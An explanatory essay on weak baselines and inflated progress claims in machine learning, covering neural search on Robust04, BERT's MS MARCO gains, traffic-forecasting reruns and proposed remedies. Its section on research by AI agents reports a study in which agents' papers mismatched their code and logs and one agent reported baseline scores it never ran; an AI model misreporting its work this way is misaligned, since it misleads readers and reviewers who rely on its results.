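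*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) renewed the criticism for neural networks. Lin and three colleagues then tested it on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles. Their paper, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu et al., 2019), gathered 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that report average precision on this collection. Average precision is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

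| Share of papers | All 109 | The 18 with neural methods |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC system of 2004 | 33% | 44% |
| Best result below that median | 23% | 22% |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 60% | 67% |
| Best result above the best TREC system of 2004 | 6% | 0% |

RM3 is a simple way to expand a query. It searches once, adds common words from the top results to the query and searches again. The highest score in any of the papers was 0.369, from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory rather than accuracy, so not every low score was a failed attempt at a record.

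Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to a well-tuned RM3 search. Only DRMM improved it significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315 in one of the two test set-ups. In its original paper, DRMM had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279. DRMM therefore still improved on the stronger baseline, but by 4% instead of 9%, and its original score was lower than the tuned search's score without a neural model.

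### A sudden jump with BERT

In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho used BERT, a language model first trained on a large amount of general text, to rank passages on MS MARCO, a public test built from real search queries. A ranking scores higher the closer its first relevant passage is to the top. Until this work, a sceptic could reasonably have said that neural networks added little to document search unless they had huge private logs of user clicks.

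*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports leaderboard scores of 0.165 for BM25, 0.281 for the best system on 2 January, and 0.359 for BERT five days later. BERT's 28% gain was over the strongest competitor rather than a weak baseline, and at least two other teams confirmed it within weeks. Lin withdrew his scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for a journal issue dated December 2019.

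BERT's success is the best argument against declaring that a field has stalled. Lin was wrong about where the field was heading. Reruns can only test models that already exist, so four failures out of five were not evidence about a model trained in a completely different way. But BERT did not make the earlier gains real, and Lin was right about the papers he criticised. The older networks still lost to a tuned keyword search, and a later test with different implementations gave the same result.

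### How far traffic forecasting has come

Traffic forecasting has no shared evaluation like TREC, but the BasicTS+ benchmark tested both DCRNN, from 2017, and the later D²STGNN in the same pipeline. D²STGNN's MAE is 4–8% lower on the five datasets for which both scores appear above. The total gain from DCRNN to D²STGNN is therefore about as large as one or two real 5% improvements. This may slightly overstate the progress, since the group that built the benchmark also developed D²STGNN.

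Published scores make progress look much larger. D²STGNN improves on the published DCRNN scores on PEMS04 by 14–26%, compared with 7% on the careful rerun. Even the order of models can change. In the scores published with STG-NCDE in 2022, its error was 23% below that of Graph WaveNet, a network from 2019. In the BasicTS+ rerun, Graph WaveNet's error is 2% below STG-NCDE's published error. The two scores come from different code, so the 2% difference doesn't show which model is better, but the rerun does eliminate STG-NCDE's 23% lead.

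Those who doubt the value of this work can also point out that D²STGNN's error on PEMS04 is only 9% below HA+LR's, and that STID nearly matches D²STGNN without a graph. These results are hard to reconcile with a literature in which almost every new network outperforms its baselines.

The best reply to sceptics is that PEMS04 favours their case. Deep models have a clearer lead on METR-LA and a very large one on the mouse recordings, and in global weather forecasting they had to match much stronger competing methods. The evidence is much more consistent with slow progress that papers have exaggerated than with no progress.

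A very large reported improvement can be a sign of a weak baseline. In their review of fluid simulation, McGreivy and Hakim noticed that articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. Several of these report speed-ups of two to five times, while many articles with weak baselines claim speed-ups of hundreds or thousands of times.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now carry out a whole machine-learning study, and they make some of the same mistakes as human researchers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. All three tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so we can't compare the agents' rate of weak baselines with the rates for human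 papers.

They do count other problems, after checking each paper against its code and logs:

| Share of papers | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings do not match the code or logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Too few experiments, such as one seed or one small dataset | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments or baselines missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |

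Kimi Code sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run. Even a careful reader could not detect this from the results table. An automatic reviewer that saw only the papers rated Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission to a leading conference (5.45 versus 5.42 out of 10). Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs.

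Zhang and colleagues did not inspect the code behind human papers in the same way, so we cannot tell from the table how much worse the agents are than people. Stronger models have also replaced the ones they tested, but more recent evidence is still mixed. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the context of 152 conference papers and found that the agents often failed to reach the human researchers' key decisions, although a different decision is not always worse.

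One possible safeguard is to have agents review each other's work. *AutoResearch* (2026), which presents a system that does this, reports 5 problems in that system's research, compared with 11 to 27 for other systems. But the developers were comparing their own system with its rivals, which is the usual setting for a weak baseline.

AI can also make weak baselines easier to avoid. The baselines that Claude Opus 5 built in half an hour came close to or beat many published deep models, so lack of time is no longer a good reason to leave out a strong baseline.

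### Remedies and what they cost

The main proposals deal with different causes, and none covers them all.

| Proposal | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model card | Hidden differences in inputs or shared parameters | Poor tuning, lucky seeds | About a page of writing |
| Shared benchmark | Copied scores, inconsistent protocols | Simple methods that nobody enters | Building and maintaining it |
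| Matched lookback | A baseline with too little history | Missing calendar inputs | Finding older data |
| Several seeds | Lucky or failed training runs | A baseline that is weak on every seed | Repeated training |
| Different rules for reviewers | Pressure to report a win | Honest mistakes | More work for reviewers and researchers |

Moretti and colleagues propose publishing a short form, called a model card, with each model. The card lists the length of the input window, the treatment of missing values, the scaling and any calendar inputs. It also lists which parameters the series share, how the model processes time and space, and how its computation grows with more data. Cards for PatchTST and iTransformer would have made it obvious that only one of them used calendar inputs. The card has no field for the number of settings tried or seeds used, and adding both would take two lines. Moretti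 and colleagues fill in an example, but they do not test whether cards lead to better comparisons.

Shared benchmarks have a longer history, with mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues built an online database of search results so that researchers could compare new methods with the best old ones. Their paper inspired workshops and conference sessions on reproducible research, according to Kharazmi and colleagues, but researchers kept the habits it criticised. In seven later papers on diversification, none of the baselines were strong. Yang and colleagues found that weak baselines were still common ten years after Armstrong's study. TREC had published its best scores all along, so publishing them was clearly not enough.

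Benchmarks seem to work better when everyone has to look at them. Lin describes how papers on language processing repeat the previous results table and add a row, which creates an unofficial leaderboard. Copying rows carries risks, but it makes the strongest competitor hard to leave out. In music search, an annual evaluation showed that results on several tasks had stopped improving, and researchers moved on to new problems. MS MARCO's leaderboard showed the size of BERT's gain within days. Rodrigues published the code for his nine transport set-ups for the same purpose, and reused the set-ups in the Chronos-2 follow-up.

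Matching the lookback window across methods has a measured effect, at least for the London crash counts. But a short shared window can handicap a linear model, so it is better to make the same history available to every method and choose how much each one uses based on validation data.

Training each model with more random seeds makes it easier to tell whether a lead is real. Suppose two traffic-forecasting models each have an MAE that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model's MAE is 0.3 lower than the other's. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28, so the lead could easily be luck. Ten runs each require ten times as much training but reduce the standard error to 0.09, which makes the lead convincing.

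A seemingly easier alternative to testing a method on a strong baseline is to test it on many weak ones. Kharazmi and colleagues found that this helped only if the method significantly improved at least three quarters of the weak baselines. Even then, the result mostly indicated that the method would not make a strong baseline worse.

McGreivy and Hakim think incentives are a large part of the problem, because journals and conferences reward novelty and positive results. They suggest that reviewers should accept papers whose method loses to a baseline, but reject papers that make unfair comparisons. They also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before anyone runs the experiments and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Registered reports remove the reward for a weak baseline, but they suit planned comparisons better than exploratory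 work, in which researchers change the model as they go. McGreivy and Hakim admit that most of their reforms would not benefit machine-learning researchers, who would do more work and report more failures.

McGreivy and Hakim also want funding agencies to pay scientists to set up challenges in other fields like CASP, a long-running and successful protein-folding challenge. CASP's organisers set the problem and the measure of success, so entrants don't choose a baseline. The new challenges would use problems that standard methods cannot solve or solve only with great effort. The M competitions have played a similar role in forecasting, and Moretti and colleagues credit them with showing how well models can do when many series share the same parameters.
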